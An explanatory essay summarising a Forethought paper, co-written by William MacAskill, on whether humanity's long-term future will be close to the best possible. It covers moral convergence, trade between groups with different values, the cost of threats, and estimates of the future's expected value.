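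Some present agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after years of pressure from the American government. Past moral progress isn't a reliable guide to the future either. Forethought points out that people who hold modern values will naturally think history has moved in the right direction. Many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting, which chickens can't do, and engineers might design conscious machines that never complain about serving people.

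Superintelligent advisers could correct people's mistakes, but people would still have to want the advice. Forethought gives the example of someone buying a birthday present for his partner. He might suspect that after countless years of moral reflection he would give the money to strangers instead, but he would probably buy the present anyway. People would be just as reluctant to accept the conclusions of Yudkowsky's machine if they had to approve them before it acted.

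Another hope is that people will become generous once they are rich enough to have everything they want for themselves. Forethought's figures for today's billionaires are weak evidence against this. Their wealth of about $16 trillion would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6 per cent of those earnings, though some may leave much more to charity when they die. Some selfish desires also have no natural limit. Someone who wants shrines to himself, for example, may want more however many he has.

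Forethought's main argument applies whether or not there is an objectively correct morality. If there is one, Forethought expects most people to find it strange, so they may learn what it requires and not do it, or avoid learning about it. If there isn't, people who start with different values and think about them in different ways have no reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who both want as much happiness as possible would have to agree on what happiness is and which experiences contain the most of it. People might still agree, but anyone who, like Yudkowsky, hopes that their wishes will largely cohere has to explain why they would. Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts were even more hopeful, and thought that even a world dictator would probably discover what is good and pursue it.

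### When trade might be enough

Forethought puts more hope in a minority who work out what is good and trade with everyone else. A collector who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can buy most of them without owning much of the world's wealth, because few others want them as much. Similarly, if most people care little about conscious machines but could treat them well at almost no cost, the few who care a great deal could pay the rest to do so.

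The best trades are between people who want different amounts. Suppose two groups are dividing a hundred galaxies. The first wants a peaceful, prosperous civilisation and would be almost completely satisfied with one galaxy. The second wants as many happy beings as possible, so each additional galaxy is worth as much to it as the one before. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes the other ninety-nine, both get nearly everything they want.

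If both groups want as much as possible and they want different things, an equal split gives each only half. Trade can't improve on this unless some use of a galaxy suits both. For example, if one group values bliss and the other wisdom, they could create beings with both. But Forethought thinks such combinations are unlikely when each group has a very exact idea of what is best. If Annie and Bob both value worship above everything but worship different gods, they may have nothing to trade. Either of them might do better trading with Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment.

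This matters most if, on the correct moral view, more is always better. People who hold that view would then compete with everyone else whose wishes have no limit, including those who always want more shrines. Forethought guesses, very roughly, that altruists would be ten times as common among people with such wishes as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, altruists would make up only one in a hundred of those competing for the distant galaxies. They might also disagree among themselves about what is good.

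The timing of the bargain also matters. People who strike a deal while they still want houses and medicine might give up their claims to distant galaxies for very little. Once they have everything they can use at home, they may want the galaxies too. Trade also can't help a good cause if the few people in power don't care about it, or if a majority bans what a minority values most.

### What threats could cost

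Moral trade also creates opportunities for malicious people and for those willing to act like them. In one of Forethought's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat many animals unless he gives her some of his resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he gives in, she may use the resources for something he considers worthless. Either way, he will probably wish she had never been there. People with good values may be especially vulnerable to such threats because they care about others and may be unwilling to make threats of their own.

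How much damage carrying out threats does depends partly on how good and bad things add up. Suppose a future contains a million units of good and 1,000 units of bad, added by people who carried out their threats. Suppose too that value is bounded, so that no future can be worth more than 100.

If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, the result is 999,000. This is far above the limit, so the future is worth the full 100. If we instead apply the limit to the good and the bad separately, the good is worth 100. The total is then 0 if the bad has a limit of −100, or 100 − 1,000 = −900 if the bad has no limit. If each unit of bad counts as much as 2,000 units of good, the bad comes to 2 million, and the future is worse than nothing even if we subtract first.

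The table gives Forethought's conclusions if people use a small but meaningful share of the future's resources to carry out threats.

| How value adds up | Bad things weigh much more than good | Is a mostly great future likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, good and bad combined first | No | Likely |
| Upper limit, good and bad combined first | Yes | Unlikely |
| Upper limit, good and bad counted separately | Either | Unlikely, and the future may be worse than nothing |
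| No upper limit | No | Uncertain, and unlikely unless other views can share its resources |
| No upper limit | Yes | Unlikely |

Forethought thinks that if these threats could be prevented, trade would fall short only on views that say the future always gets better in proportion to its resources. So preventing threats would help on most of the views it considers, perhaps even if doing so required large sacrifices. It also recommends giving a small share of resources to every view that is easy to satisfy, since this would take very little from the others.

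Forethought says that it hasn't studied threats in depth and that little public research exists, partly because writing about threats might encourage people to make them. Nobody knows how much of the future's resources people would spend on carrying out threats. The researcher Tobias Baumann suggests making a machine care about something harmless as well as its real aims, so that anyone who threatens it will threaten the harmless thing instead. This would work only if the person making the threat believed that the machine cared about the harmless thing. Some groups might also reject a law against threats because they would expect to gain by making them.

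### Could selfishness get there?

Perhaps a good future doesn't require anyone to aim at the good. Forethought compares the future to a ship whose crew care only about their wages but may still reach the right island if the owners pay them to sail there. Self-interest has also made the world much richer, as Adam Smith's example of the butcher and baker suggests.

Forethought describes one set of assumptions under which selfishness alone might make the future nearly as good as possible. The first is that the value of a future is the total well-being in it, and the second is that anyone who has a truly good experience can tell that it is good. People seeking the best life for themselves might then all discover the same wonderful experiences.

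But the paper presents neither belief with confidence, and selfish people might still miss the best future even if both are true. They have no reason to create happy people who are of no use to them, and they may create unhappy ones who are useful, such as conscious machines that work as servants. The best experiences might also be so alien that no human could have them and remain the same person, in which case nobody would seek them for selfish reasons. And if nature or beauty has value apart from anyone's enjoyment, people who care only about themselves will protect too little of it.

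Many purposes require knowledge, so even selfish people will produce some. But someone who reads only to get ahead will own far fewer books than someone who loves books for their own sake. Forethought concludes that selfishness could make the future much better than the present but still well short of the best possible. Customers in Smith's market could refuse to buy bad bread, but the people and machines in these examples have less influence than that.

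### How narrow is the target?

All this depends on the premise that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. Someone with ordinary moral views may doubt it, because she may think that if everyone is healthy, free and happy, filling another billion galaxies with people would add almost nothing. On her view, many futures come close to the best, and most of the trades Forethought hopes for are unnecessary.

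Forethought can reply that her ideal civilisation might contain wrongs she hasn't noticed, as past societies did. It might mistreat animals or conscious machines, for example, and people today disagree about how to treat either. This makes even her target smaller than it looks, but it is still larger than the target of someone who wants every galaxy to produce the greatest possible happiness. Much of the essay's pessimism about trade comes from views like that one, and Forethought says we should be very uncertain about which view is right.

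Forethought's rough calculation suggests that raising humanity's chance of survival if values converge widely could add more value than seeking power for your own values if they don't. Each person may seem to have a reason to seek that power when the target is narrow and people won't agree about where it is. Suppose first that nobody's values converge and that the future is on course to achieve only a hundred-millionth of what you could achieve with complete power. If you spend your life increasing your power a hundredfold, the future achieves about a millionth. Now suppose that values converge widely, that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and that a future in which it survives is worth 10 per cent of the best. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would then add as much value as all that power, and Forethought thinks a determined person could raise it by more.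 The percentages are assumptions made for the calculation, not forecasts.

William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, gives his own estimate. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. Some of the essay's arguments raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and further work brought it down to between 5 and 10 per cent. An expected value is an average, so it could reflect a small chance of a nearly perfect future or a good chance of a much poorer one. Suppose the future achieves exactly 5 per cent, with five thriving galaxies and ninety-five empty ones. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible would regret losing 95 per cent of it, but someone with ordinary moral views might not see why the other ninety-five galaxies were needed.
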